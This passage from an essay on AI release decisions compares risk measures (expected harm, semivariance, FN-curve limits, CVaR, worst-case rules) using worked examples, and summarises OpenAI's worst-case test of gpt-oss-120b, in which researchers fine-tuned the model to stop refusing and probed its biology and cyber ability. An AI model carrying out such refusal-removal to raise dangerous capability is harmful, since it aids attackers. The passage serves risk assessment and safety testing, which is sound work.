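Suppose a city's hospitals can treat 100 seriously injured people at once, and that 10% of treated patients and 50% of untreated patients die. Ten attacks, months apart, that each injure 100 people would kill 100 people in total. One attack that injures 1,000 would kill 460 people, 10 of the 100 who are treated and 450 of the 900 who are not.

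Another reason to give very large harms more than proportional weight is that a developer can't recall published model weights, as Zhang (2026) emphasises in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. If the developer hosts the model, it may be able to prevent a second attack after the first, but once attackers can download the model, others can copy the first attacker's method for as long as it works.

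Irreversibility also makes waiting more valuable, since a developer that holds back a model's weights can still publish them later. Suppose there is a 10% chance that publication now would lead to $20 billion of harm. Six months of further testing would reveal the danger if it exists, and would cost society $1 billion in delayed benefits. Waiting would prevent $2 billion of expected harm at a cost of $1 billion, so the developer should wait. Irreversibility can therefore justify a good deal of caution even if the developer gives large harms no extra weight.

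All of this supports the view that large harms tend to grow beyond a simple estimate, and that publishing weights makes them more likely. It supports a penalty that rises faster than L only if the developer also believes that its figure for L leaves out some of these effects.

### Whether the extra harm belongs in L

One objection is that the developer should include the knock-on effects in L and give L no extra weight. *Understanding Risk Tolerance Criteria* (2012), a paper from the process-safety consultancy Primatech, uses the example of a plant that loses ten pumps at once. The loss may exceed the price of ten pumps because the plant can't run without them, but an analyst can include the lost production in the damage estimate.

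Hospital overload also belongs in the estimate of harm. An analyst who models it properly will enter 460 deaths for the large attack, which makes it 4.6 times as bad as the ten smaller ones together. If the analyst then squares the deaths in each attack, the ratio rises to about 212. An analyst who chose squaring because disasters overwhelm hospitals therefore counts the overload twice. The estimate should also reflect that published weights cannot be recalled, by including a higher chance of repeated attacks and a larger total when they happen.

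One reply is that extra weight on very large harms can make up for the losses that L always leaves out. L covers only the stated period and only the harms that someone has managed to price. A cyberattack that did $1 trillion of damage in a year would probably keep doing damage afterwards, and it might weaken governments and markets in ways that no estimate covers.

I think this reply works, but only for a modest amount of extra weight, because the addition should roughly match the harm that the estimate omits. If a developer believes that a $1 trillion disaster would do as much unpriced harm as priced harm, it should count the disaster double. The combined measure in the previous section did this with a weight of 0.001 per billion dollars. Squaring alone counts that disaster a million times as much as a $1 billion harm, while proportional weight counts it a thousand times as much. To justify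 squaring as a correction for omissions, the developer would have to believe that the estimate misses 99.9% of the disaster's harm.

Another reply is that, even if L is complete, a dollar lost matters more to people who have already lost a lot. Economists often represent this with a logarithm, so that halving someone's income is equally bad whatever the income was. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year. If losses are spread evenly, losing 1% of that is only 0.5% worse on the logarithmic scale than under proportional weighting. Losing half is 39% worse, and losing 90% is about 2.6 times as bad. Model B's $1 trillion is about 1% of world output, so this argument adds almost nothing to its weight.

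The argument for giving very large harms more than proportional weight is stronger if the losses fall on a few people, but it then depends on how much each person loses, not on the total. A $100,000 loss leaves each victim equally badly off whether ten thousand people lose that much, for a total of $1 billion, or ten million do, for a total of $1 trillion.

Human extinction is different because there would be no recovery and no later generations. An L that covers one year would leave out nearly everything that matters about extinction, and raising a dollar figure to a power would not account for what is missing. For extinction, the limit on probability described earlier is a better tool than a large exponent.

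### British and Dutch limits on industrial accidents

Regulators of chemical plants have argued about extra weight for decades. They draw the risk curve with deaths on one axis and yearly frequency on the other, both on logarithmic scales, and call it an FN curve. Then they draw a limit on the same chart. TU Delft gives the general form of the limit as

frequency of n or more deaths ≤ C / n^α,

where C sets the height of the line and α its steepness. With α = 1, ten times as many deaths must be ten times less frequent. With α = 2, they must be a hundred times less frequent.

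If a plant can have only one size of accident, which kills n people and occurs with frequency p, the limit becomes p × n^α ≤ C. The slope α therefore has the same effect as the exponent in the previous section. With a slope of 1, models A and B would rank equally, and with a slope of 2, they would rank as they do under target semivariance with a target of zero.

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, later guidance for inspecting sites with major accident hazards, extends this point into a line with a slope of 1, so the frequency limit halves when the number of deaths doubles. The Dutch line sets a limit of 0.001 a year for accidents that kill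 one or more people (C = 0.001) and has a slope of 2, so doubling the number of deaths cuts the limit to a quarter.

| Deaths in one accident | British limit per year | Dutch limit per year | British limit divided by Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | 500 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1,000 |
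| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 10,000 |

Under the British line, a plant whose accidents would all kill the same number of people may cause 0.01 expected deaths a year, whatever that number is. Under the Dutch line, the limit falls from 0.0001 expected deaths a year if each accident would kill ten people to 0.000001 if each would kill a thousand.

Neither country derived its line from a theory of how bad large accidents are. HSE based its figure on Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial installations on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the risk there, and ministers judged that, after improvements, it was only just tolerable. HSE calls its limits guidelines and warns that this one may not suit burst dams, crushes in sports stadiums, or risks even less like those of a chemical plant. The Danish agency reviewed the Dutch line and a Flemish one with the same slope,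 and found no argument for a slope of exactly 2, since nobody can quantify the reasons for a steep slope.

The agency suggests that the slope could be 1 for accidents with up to about three to five deaths, which emergency services handle routinely, and could be steeper than 2 above 500 to 1,000 deaths. A rule like this makes sense for the area around a factory, but a steep line sets extremely low limits at the scale of an AI catastrophe. For a million deaths, the Dutch formula would allow a frequency of one in a quadrillion a year, and no test of an AI model could show that the model met this limit.

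Dutch practice isn't uniform either. *Safety Standards* describes a rule that a technical committee proposed for floods and other national risks, which limits

expected deaths + 3 × the standard deviation of deaths.

Under this rule, a 1% yearly chance of one death scores about 0.31 and a 0.01% yearly chance of 100 deaths scores about 3.01, although both average 0.01 deaths a year. The factor of 3 gives odd results at high probabilities, since a 50% chance of one death scores 2 and a certain death scores 1. By contrast, the cost-benefit analyses for the Netherlands' flood defences value deaths in proportion to their number, according to *How safe is safe enough?*, a Dutch thesis on safety policy.

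The written limits may also matter less than they appear to. Ale (2005), in *Tolerable or Acceptable*, compared British and Dutch regulation and found that land use and levels of risk ended up very similar, despite large differences in law and history. Dutch authorities may allow risks above the limit if they give reasons, and must justify even risks below it.

HSE moved away from giving large accidents extra weight. In guidance it has since withdrawn, HSE told inspectors to rely on expected deaths, because research had questioned explicit mathematical penalties for scale. HSE kept another form of caution, which requires operators to spend more on a safety measure than its benefits are worth. The suggested maximum in the guidance is ten times as much for risks close to the limit. A developer could adopt a similar rule for safeguards without deciding how much worse one large harm is than many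 small ones.

### Signals of future trouble

Some proposals measure the social cost of an accident by raising the number of deaths to a power, usually above 1. The best-known criticism of this approach is *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), by Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, psychologists who study how people perceive risk. Drawing on several empirical studies, they concluded that there was not enough justification for using any function of the number of deaths, whatever its exponent.

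Their reason is that people treat accidents as signals. An accident that does little direct harm can have enormous consequences if it convinces people that worse ones are likely. They recommend that analysts abandon formulas based on deaths alone and instead describe in detail the events and consequences that would follow an accident.

For AI, this fits the view that consequences belong in L. A failed attack that kills nobody might reveal a way round the safeguards of every major model, and squaring its death toll of zero would not capture that. But a strong public reaction is not always a harm, because justified alarm may lead developers to fix the weakness and prevent a later disaster. If the alarm is unjustified, society may lose useful services, and that loss belongs in L. A developer that counted all public alarm as harm would have a reason to hide small incidents.

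### Inconsistent verdicts

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, objected to limits of any slope on the FN curve. Their objections also apply to the limits set at several thresholds for models A and B, at the end of the section on probability of harm, because those limits are of the same kind.

Under such a limit, whether a plant passes depends only on the point where its curve comes closest to the line or rises furthest above it. Under the British line, a plant fails if its only possible accident kills 100 people and has a yearly frequency of 0.00011, which amounts to 0.011 expected deaths a year. Another plant, whose curve runs 1% below the line from 1 to 1,000 deaths, passes even though it has about 0.074 expected deaths a year, nearly seven times as many.

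The more serious criticism of FN-criterion lines is that they are inconsistent. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, restate the proof with two systems, each allowed at most 1/n accidents a year with n or more deaths. One system has 0.1 accidents a year with 10 deaths each, and the other has 0.01 accidents a year with 100 deaths each, so both are exactly at their limits. If a regulator assesses them together, the limit doubles to 2/n, and the pair should again be exactly at it. But accidents with at least 10 deaths now have a frequency of 0.11 a year, against a permitted 0.2. The combined score, which is the ratio of these two figures, is 0.55 instead of 1.

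An operator could exploit this gap. If both systems exceeded their separate limits by 50%, each would fail alone, but the pair would pass if assessed together, with a score of about 0.83. A developer with two models could likewise get a different result by assessing them as one programme.

Evans and Verlander prefer to minimise expected disutility, the average badness of accidents. In the example, each system has one expected death a year and the pair has two, so a limit on expected deaths leads to the same decision whether the systems are judged separately or together. Squared deaths also add up across systems if the analyst squares the deaths in each accident separately, but not if the analyst squares the whole year's total, as the hundred releases like model A showed. The developer has to choose one of these methods and use it consistently.

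### The exponent and the multiplier

Expected harm plus a multiple λ of target semivariance fits Evans and Verlander's advice. It is the average of the penalty

L + λ × max(L − t, 0)²,

so the developer assigns each size of harm a number for how bad it is, and averages these numbers by probability. Decision theorists call this an expected-utility rule. The penalty depends only on how large the harm is, whereas tail averages give weight according to an outcome's rank among the worst.

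Averaging penalties keeps the ranking of two models the same when an unrelated event might block either release, whereas the mean plus upper semideviation can reverse it. Suppose model X is certain to do $1 billion of harm and model Y has a 50% chance of doing $1.3 billion. By the mean plus upper semideviation, X scores about $1 billion and Y about $1.11 billion, so X is better. Now suppose a regulator has a 50% chance of blocking whichever model the developer picks. X's score falls to about $0.85 billion and Y's to about $0.81 billion, so Y is better, although the chance of a block has nothing to do with either model. Under any expected-utility rule, such as an average of penalties, the chance of a block halves both scores and leaves their order unchanged.

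Consistency doesn't determine how fast the penalty should rise, since a developer that used an exponent of 1.5 instead of 2, or left λ at zero, would be just as consistent. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, observe that the choice of criteria for acceptable risk can reflect an ethical viewpoint that people rarely make explicit. Here the exponent and the multiplier reflect that viewpoint, and small changes to them matter a great deal. The table scores models A and B by the average of L raised to a power, with no separate term for expected harm.

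| Exponent | B's score divided by A's | Yearly chance of B's harm that would tie with A | Certain yearly harm as bad as B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | $0.1 billion |
| 1.2 | about 4 | 1 in 40,000 | $0.46 billion |
| 1.5 | about 32 | 1 in 316,000 | $2.2 billion |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | $10 billion |

The multiplier λ has a similar effect. With the square and a target of zero, B's combined score is twice A's when λ is 0.001 per billion dollars, as before, 11 times A's when λ is 0.01, and 92 times A's when λ is 0.1.

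The choice of exponent can matter more than disagreement about the facts. Raising the exponent from 1.2 to 2 changes B's score relative to A's by a factor of about 250, while superforecasters and domain experts differed by a factor of about 100 on the chance that an engineered pathogen causes extinction.

The last column shows the cost of caution. With an exponent of 2, the developer would accept a certain loss to society of $10 billion a year to avoid model B's risk, which averages $0.1 billion a year. At $10 million per life, the extra $9.9 billion is worth 990 lives a year. With an exponent of 1.2, the extra is $0.36 billion a year, or about 36 lives. I find 36 much easier to defend as an allowance for harms that L leaves out.

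People who find exponents too abstract can instead consider how many $1 billion disasters, each in a different year, would be as bad as one $1 trillion disaster. An answer of 1,000 means an exponent of 1, about 4,000 means 1.2, about 32,000 means 1.5, and a million means 2. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to define how much risk is acceptable, and a regulator could put this question to the public.

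They may not need to agree on an exact exponent. If the limit is the score of a $1 billion harm that is certain to happen every year, model A passes whatever the exponent, while model B passes if the exponent is below 4/3 and fails if it is above. To decide on B, they therefore only need to agree on whether one $1 trillion disaster is worse than 10,000 separate $1 billion disasters.

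## Tail averages and worst cases

Banks often limit their largest losses without choosing an exponent. They look only at a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1%. *Expected Shortfall*, a paper on measuring financial risk, explains that value at risk (VaR) is the smallest loss in that share, but that it is more natural to ask about the average loss. That average is called conditional value at risk (CVaR).

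### Calculating VaR and CVaR

The VaR of a release at level α is the smallest harm ℓ for which P(L ≤ ℓ) is at least α. Model A does no harm in 90% of cases, so its VaR is $1 billion at both the 95% and 99% levels. Model B does no harm in 99.99% of cases, so its VaR is zero at both levels, and would still be zero if its worst outcome were $100 trillion.

VaR has this defect because, like the probability of harm, it comes from a single point on the risk curve. The developer chooses a size of harm to find P(L > t), whereas VaR is the size of harm at a chosen probability. Neither measure depends on how severe the harms beyond that point are. VaR can also jump. A programme of 100 independent releases like model B has a 99% VaR of zero, because the chance of any catastrophe is just under 1%. Adding one more release raises the VaR to $1 trillion.

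CVaR at 95% is the average harm in the worst 5% of cases. With model A, all of those cases do $1 billion of harm, so the CVaR is $1 billion. With model B, the worst 5% consists of the 0.01% of cases with a catastrophe and another 4.99% with no harm at all:

(0.01% / 5%) × $1 trillion = $2 billion.

At 99%, model A's CVaR is still $1 billion and model B's is $10 billion. *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2000) lists mean excess loss, mean shortfall and tail VaR as other names for CVaR. Unlike VaR, CVaR satisfies all four coherence axioms (Rockafellar and Uryasev, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, 2002).

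A careless definition can ruin the calculation for a model like B. Many texts define CVaR as the average of all losses at or above the VaR. Model B's VaR is zero and every outcome is at or above zero, so this definition gives B's ordinary average of $100 million. Averaging only the losses strictly above the VaR gives $1 trillion. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, point out that the usual definitions agree when losses vary continuously but can differ when they come in jumps, and that some versions then lose coherence. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, use a formula that works in either case:

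CVaR = the minimum over η of η + E[max(L − η, 0)] / (1 − α).

Here η is a trial target, and the expected value is the expected excess over it, the n = 1 member of the family that includes target semivariance. At 99%, with losses in billions of dollars, the formula gives 0.1 / 0.01 = 10 for model B when η is zero and more for any higher η, so model B's CVaR is $10 billion. For model A, the formula also gives 10 when η is zero, but only 1 when η is 1, so model A's CVaR is $1 billion.

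### The size of the tail

| Share of cases in the tail | CVaR of model A | CVaR of model B | Exponent that gives the same ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (expected harm) | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion | 1 |
| 10% | $1 billion | $1 billion | 1 |
| 5% | $1 billion | $2 billion | 1.1 |
| 1% | $1 billion | $10 billion | 1.33 |
| 0.1% | $1 billion | $100 billion | 1.67 |
| 0.01% or less | $1 billion | $1 trillion | 2 |

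When the tail covers 10% of cases or more, it contains all the harm either model can do. CVaR is then expected harm divided by the tail share, and the two models score the same. As the tail shrinks below 10%, model A's score stays at $1 billion, because every case in the tail does that much harm. Model B's score keeps rising until the tail contains only the catastrophe.

The tail share is therefore a value judgement, like the exponent in semivariance. A developer that shrinks the tail from 10% to 0.1% goes from treating the models alike to treating B as 100 times worse, with no change in the evidence. The last column matches the two approaches for this pair of models only, but it gives some idea of how much caution a tail share implies.

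A tail share looks more like a technical setting than an exponent does, so it is easier to choose one that gives the desired answer. Chatrath and colleagues require evaluators to fix the loss function, the tail share and the limit before they see the final test results. The same requirement would suit a release decision, preferably with someone other than the developer choosing the tail share.

Some useful safeguards also leave CVaR unchanged. If better monitoring cut the chance of model A's harm from 10% to 1%, it would prevent $90 million of expected harm a year, but the CVaR at 99% would stay at $1 billion. Harm outside the tail doesn't affect CVaR either. If the tail is the worst 10% of outcomes, a model with a 10% chance of doing $10 billion of harm has a CVaR of $10 billion, whether it does no harm or $5 billion of harm in the other 90% of cases.

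A developer can fix this by averaging CVaR with expected harm. With equal weights and CVaR taken at the 99% level, model A scores $0.55 billion and model B scores $5.05 billion. The better monitoring now lowers A's score to about $0.51 billion, still a small drop given that it prevents nine tenths of the harm.

### Rank and size

If 10,000 equally likely versions of the coming year are ranked from least to most harmful, expected harm gives each a weight of 1/10,000. VaR at 99% puts all the weight on the 9,900th, and CVaR at 99% gives a weight of 1/100 to each of the 100 most harmful. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) treats all three as members of one family, in which a year's weight depends only on its rank.

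Semivariance weights a harm by its size, whereas CVaR weights it by its rank. If model B's catastrophe did $2 trillion of damage instead of $1 trillion, it would still rank as the worst outcome, so its weight under CVaR would not change and the CVaR would double. The target semivariance at t = 0 would quadruple. Halving either the probability or the severity of B's harm would lower the 99% CVaR from $10 billion to $5 billion, but halving the severity would reduce the semivariance more than halving the probability.

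Weighting by rank makes the importance of one harm depend on which other harms are possible. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of fraud and can do no other harm. A filter that prevents the fraud lowers CVaR at 99% from $1 billion to zero. Now suppose the model also has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, in years without the fraud. The larger harm makes up the entire worst 1% of outcomes, so CVaR is $1 trillion with or without the filter, even though the filter prevents the same fraud as before. With target semivariance, the filter would be worth the same in both cases.

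### Buchak's defence of weighting by rank

Expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, allows people to weight outcomes by size but not by their rank from worst to best. In the philosophy paper *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Lara Buchak argues that this is too strict.

She describes two people who would both rather have $50 than a coin flip between nothing and $100. Alice needs $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he wants to be sure of getting something. The orthodox theory can explain Bob's choice only by treating him as if, like Alice, he valued the second $50 less. A developer that uses semivariance reasons like Alice, because it believes each further billion of harm is worse than the one before. A developer that uses CVaR is more like Bob, because it counts every billion equally but will accept more harm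 on average in return for protection against the worst outcomes.

Buchak thinks that choosing what to do depends on how much each outcome matters, how likely it is, and how far a person is willing to risk something worse for a chance of something better. Under the orthodox theory, everyone should go by the average, but Buchak thinks reasonable people can differ in how much risk they accept.

Part of her case rests on a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose someone is cautious only because each extra dollar is worth less to them, and they would refuse a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110 however rich they were. They must then refuse a coin flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum at all, which is far more cautious than real people are. Weighting harm by size can become extreme in a similar way. With an exponent of 2, each dollar of a $1 trillion harm counts 1,000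 times as much as each dollar of a $1 billion harm. CVaR at 99% weights an outcome at no more than 100 times its probability, however large the harm.

*Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) sets out the mathematics. Expected utility can start from the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by the chance of doing at least that well. Buchak replaces that chance, q, with r(q), where the function r represents a person's attitude to risk and rises continuously from 0 to 1. For a release with a chance p of doing harm h, and no other possible harm, this gives a weighted harm of

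h × (1 − r(1 − p)).

If r(q) = q, the result is expected harm. If r(q) = q², a cautious attitude, model A scores $0.19 billion and model B $0.20 billion. Both scores are about twice the model's expected harm, so even a quite cautious rank weighting may barely separate the two models. For CVaR at 99%, r stays at zero until the chance of avoiding harm reaches 99%, then rises in a straight line to 1. Buchak assumes that r never stays level, so CVaR alone falls outside her theory, but the average of CVaR and expected harm meets her conditions. Because r is flat up to 99%, CVaR did not improve when monitoring raised model A's chance of doing no harm from 90% to 99%.

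Her best-known example is a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second choice differs from the first only in replacing an 89% chance of nothing, which both options share, with an 89% chance of $1 million. No way of valuing the three sums makes both preferences consistent with expected utility.

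Defenders of the orthodox theory reply that people who choose this way are making a mistake, because the outcome in the shared 89% of cases is the same under both options and so should not affect the choice. Buchak calls this principle global neutrality (Ahmed, reviewing her book in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*). Under it, an improvement in one possible state of the world is worth the same whatever would have happened in the others. Only one version of the year will occur. If it is the one with the $1 billion fraud, preventing the fraud helps its victims just as much whether or not a catastrophe was possible in another version.

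The objection seems stronger when applied to a release than to Bob. Bob gives up some of his own expected money to get the kind of security he wants, while a developer using CVaR might leave people exposed to fraud to improve its tail average. Ahmed notes that Buchak accepts maximising expected utility as rational and denies only that rationality requires it. If she is right, a developer can use a rank-dependent measure without being irrational, but her argument gives it no particular reason to use one and doesn't help it choose the tail.

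### Tail averages in AI evaluation

Researchers have begun to apply CVaR to AI systems, though for harms much smaller in scale than harm to society. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) gave eleven language models the same 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models rated each response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims, without being told which model had written it. The researchers combined the ratings into one score per response and averaged the worst 5% of each model's scores, or about 45 responses.

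Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest tail average, at 1.69, and Llama 3.1 405B the highest, at 8.40. Abhishek and colleagues argue that mean scores hide such differences, but their table only weakly supports this. Ranking the models by mean score gives the same order, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are close on both measures, swap places. When two models' means are within 10% of each other, their tail averages differ by at most about 13%.

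Chatrath and colleagues at Scale AI propose a procedure for deciding how much human review an AI agent needs before a company can rely on it. The company looks for the cheapest arrangement that meets a reliability target, and can add a limit on CVaR if some failures would be much worse than others. In their main example, 16 agent systems audited medical records in 750 cases, and the researchers held back half of the cases for the final check.

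Chatrath and colleagues warn that an estimate of CVaR at 99% depends on roughly the worst 1% of cases, which is about four cases in a final check with 375. They therefore want evaluators to report how many cases the estimate is based on, and to compare a cautious upper estimate with the limit. If there is too little data, evaluators should give a verdict of "insufficient evidence" rather than relax the limit.

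Neither method measures L. In SHARP, the worst 5% is a share of the prompts that researchers selected, so adding several hundred harmless prompts could lower a model's tail average without making the model safer. Abhishek and colleagues say that their scores are not calibrated to real-world harm. Chatrath and colleagues' cases represent the work a company wants done, and a sample of medical audits includes no attempts to build a weapon. For misuse, the worst 1% has to be a share of possible years, with the harm from all the attacks in each year added together, and nobody can sample possible years.

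### The worst-case rule

As the tail shrinks, CVaR approaches the largest possible harm. A developer that follows the worst-case rule compares options only by this maximum and picks the one with the smallest. Model A scores $1 billion and model B $1 trillion. If a safeguard cut the chance of B's catastrophe from one in 10,000 to one in 10 billion, B's score would still be $1 trillion.

Applied to L, the rule can forbid any capable model. Withholding a model has an L of zero by definition, so it ranks above any release that could conceivably do harm, however unlikely the harm or large the benefits. For example, a model that helps students with chemistry could, through some chain of events, help a poisoner. Chen and colleagues face a smaller version of this problem in adjusting a chatbot to keep its offensive replies within a limit. They observe that a model can meet any limit by refusing to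 answer, and that stricter limits otherwise make the model more expensive to run, perhaps without bound.

Using total harm instead of added harm makes the rule useless in a different way. If the worst case is a $1 trillion attack whether or not the developer releases the model, the two options rank equally under the rule, even if the release makes the attack a hundred times as likely.

A worst-case score also depends heavily on which scenarios the analyst thinks of, since adding one can change the score however improbable it is. Analysts often respond by considering only "credible" worst cases, but this makes the measure depend on probability again. A developer that ignores anything less likely than one in a million is in effect using VaR with a very small tail.

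Buchak's theory in *Risk and Rationality* doesn't support the rule either. It allows rational people to care about the worst outcome as one feature of a gamble among others. For someone who cared only about the worst outcome, r would be 0 for every chance short of certainty and 1 at certainty, which her conditions on r exclude. The rule makes most sense when nobody can say anything useful about the probabilities and the cautious option gives up very little. Delaying the release of weights by a month might meet both conditions, but permanently withholding a valuable model would not.

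### Worst-case capability testing

Developers also use "worst case" to describe a kind of test that has little to do with the worst-case rule. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before publishing its weights. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe requests, which provides little evidence of what an attacker could do after retraining them.

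The researchers therefore acted as the attacker, training private versions of the model to stop refusing and to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not have built a comparable model from scratch.

Overall, the modified versions did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had already judged below its "High" level of dangerous capability. In biology, "High" means giving beginners meaningful help in creating known threats. On a set of outside biology tests, the modified versions scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an existing open-weight model. They fell well short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b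 Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach "High" in either field.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities available from open models but would not advance them significantly. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. They did not give the competing open models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overstated the difference between them and OpenAI's model.

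Under the worst-case rule, the possibility of any serious misuse would have ruled out publication. OpenAI made a pessimistic assumption only about the skill and effort of someone modifying the model, then compared the modified model's ability with a threshold and with other models. The tests did not estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed or how much damage they would do, so they did not produce a value of L, let alone its maximum.

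A developer could use such results with any of the risk measures. For expected harm or CVaR, they would inform the estimate of how often skilled attackers succeed. But the developer should be careful about making every other input pessimistic too. Murray and colleagues' models of cyberattacks, for example, multiply four quantities. If their uncertainties were independent, the chance that all four lay in their worst tenth would be one in 10,000. A developer that used the product of four such values as its estimate of expected harm would overstate the harm, perhaps enormously.

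The "worst case" also depends on the adversary the testers had in mind. Someone with a larger budget, or with training methods invented after the release, might get more capability out of the same weights. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

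## Estimating severe misuse that has rarely or never happened

The example supplies exact probabilities for models A and B, but a developer with a real model B would have no trillion-dollar attacks to count. It would have to estimate both the 0.01% and the $1 trillion, and either estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. How much such an error matters depends on the risk measure.

### How errors pass through each measure

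| Measure | Model B as estimated | Catastrophe 10 times as likely | Catastrophe 10 times as severe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of more than $10 billion | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Expected harm | $0.1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| CVaR at 99% | $10 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
| Target semivariance (t = 0) | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
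| Target semideviation (t = 0) | $10 billion | $32 billion | $100 billion | $316 billion |
| Worst case | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $10 trillion | $10 trillion |

The probability of harm above a threshold doesn't depend on how far the harm exceeds it, and the worst case doesn't depend on how likely it is. Semivariance depends on both probability and severity, but it is more sensitive to severity. Overestimating probability tenfold raises semivariance tenfold, while overestimating severity tenfold raises it a hundredfold. A developer that uses semivariance should therefore put more of its effort into estimating how bad an attack could get.

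Taking the square root shrinks the hundredfold error to a tenfold one, but it doesn't make the decision any safer. A limit of 100 on the semivariance is the same as a limit of $10 billion on its square root, so an error that pushes the estimate over one limit also pushes it over the other.

Uncertainty about severity can raise the score even when the central estimate doesn't change. Suppose the analysts are no longer sure that a disaster would cause $1 trillion in harm and decide that $100 billion and $10 trillion are equally likely. Model B's expected harm rises about fivefold, to $0.5 billion, and its semivariance rises fiftyfold, to 5,000. The increase is a reasonable response to a wider range of possible disasters, but it means that a developer that reports only its best guess gets a better score than one that also reports its uncertainty.

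### What a clean record proves

An error in the probability would be hard to detect. If B's catastrophe has a yearly chance of 0.01% and the years are independent, the chance that 1,000 years pass without one is

0.9999^1,000 ≈ 90%.

An analyst who had observed 1,000 years without an incident could rule out, with 95% confidence, only yearly risks above about 0.3%. At a yearly risk of 0.3%, model B would have an expected harm of $3 billion and a semivariance of 3,000, both thirty times the figures in the example. Ruling out risks above 0.01% would take about 30,000 years without an incident. Capable language models have been public for only a few years, and four years without an incident would rule out only yearly risks above about 53%.

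A clean record also does little to settle disagreements between experts. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of severe misuse at 0.01%, another puts it at 0.1%, and the developer trusts them equally. After a year without severe misuse, the odds in favour of the lower estimate are 1.0009 to 1. After 1,000 such years, they are about 2.5 to 1.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they are calculated as if the risk were the same every year. A decade without an attack while models were weak is poor evidence of how likely an attack is once models are strong.

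Scientists can sometimes estimate the chance of a rare disaster by studying smaller events. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of asteroids in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can model how the frequency falls as the size grows. A developer could try to estimate the chance of a large attack from the many small ones in the same way, but the estimate would depend on how quickly the frequency of attacks falls as their size grows.

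### Heavy tails

A common model for harms with a heavy tail is the power law. Among harms of at least some minimum size m, the share that exceed x is

(m / x)^a,

where a is the tail index. With a = 1, a harm ten times as large is ten times as rare. With a = 2, it is a hundred times as rare. A lower index therefore means a heavier tail.

When a is 1 or less, expected harm is infinite. If a = 1, for example, harms of $10 billion to $100 billion are a tenth as common as harms of $1 billion to $10 billion but ten times the size, so both bands add the same amount to expected harm. Every tenfold band above them adds that amount again, so the sum grows without limit. When a is above 1, each band adds less than the one before, and the sum is finite.

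Squaring gives each higher band another factor of ten, so semivariance is finite only if a is above 2. CVaR, like expected harm, is an average, so it is finite only if a is above 1. Far enough into the tail, CVaR equals VaR times a / (a − 1), which is three times VaR when a = 1.5 and eleven times when a = 1.1. The probability of harm and VaR are finite for any a.

Real harm can't be infinite, since the world can't lose more than it has. An analyst can therefore cap the harm and count anything larger as equal to the cap. The table uses caps of $1 trillion and $100 trillion (roughly a year of world output) for a harm of at least $1 billion. Squared harms are in squared billions of dollars.

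| Tail index a | Average harm, cap $1 trillion | Average harm, cap $100 trillion | Average squared harm, cap $1 trillion | Average squared harm, cap $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 1.5 | $2.9 billion | $3.0 billion | 123 | 1,262 |
| 0.65 | $30 billion | $159 billion | 17,000 | 8.3 million |

With a = 1.5, making the cap 100 times higher adds 2% to the average harm but makes the semivariance about 10 times larger. The developer's score then depends mostly on where it set the cap, and it probably has no good evidence for that choice. With a = 0.65, expected harm has the same problem, but less severely.

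This is another reason to use a modest exponent, since the average of Lⁿ is finite only if a is greater than n. With a = 1.5 and an exponent of 1.2 instead of 2, raising the cap 100-fold increases the score by only about 8%.

### Records of terrorism, cybercrime and epidemics

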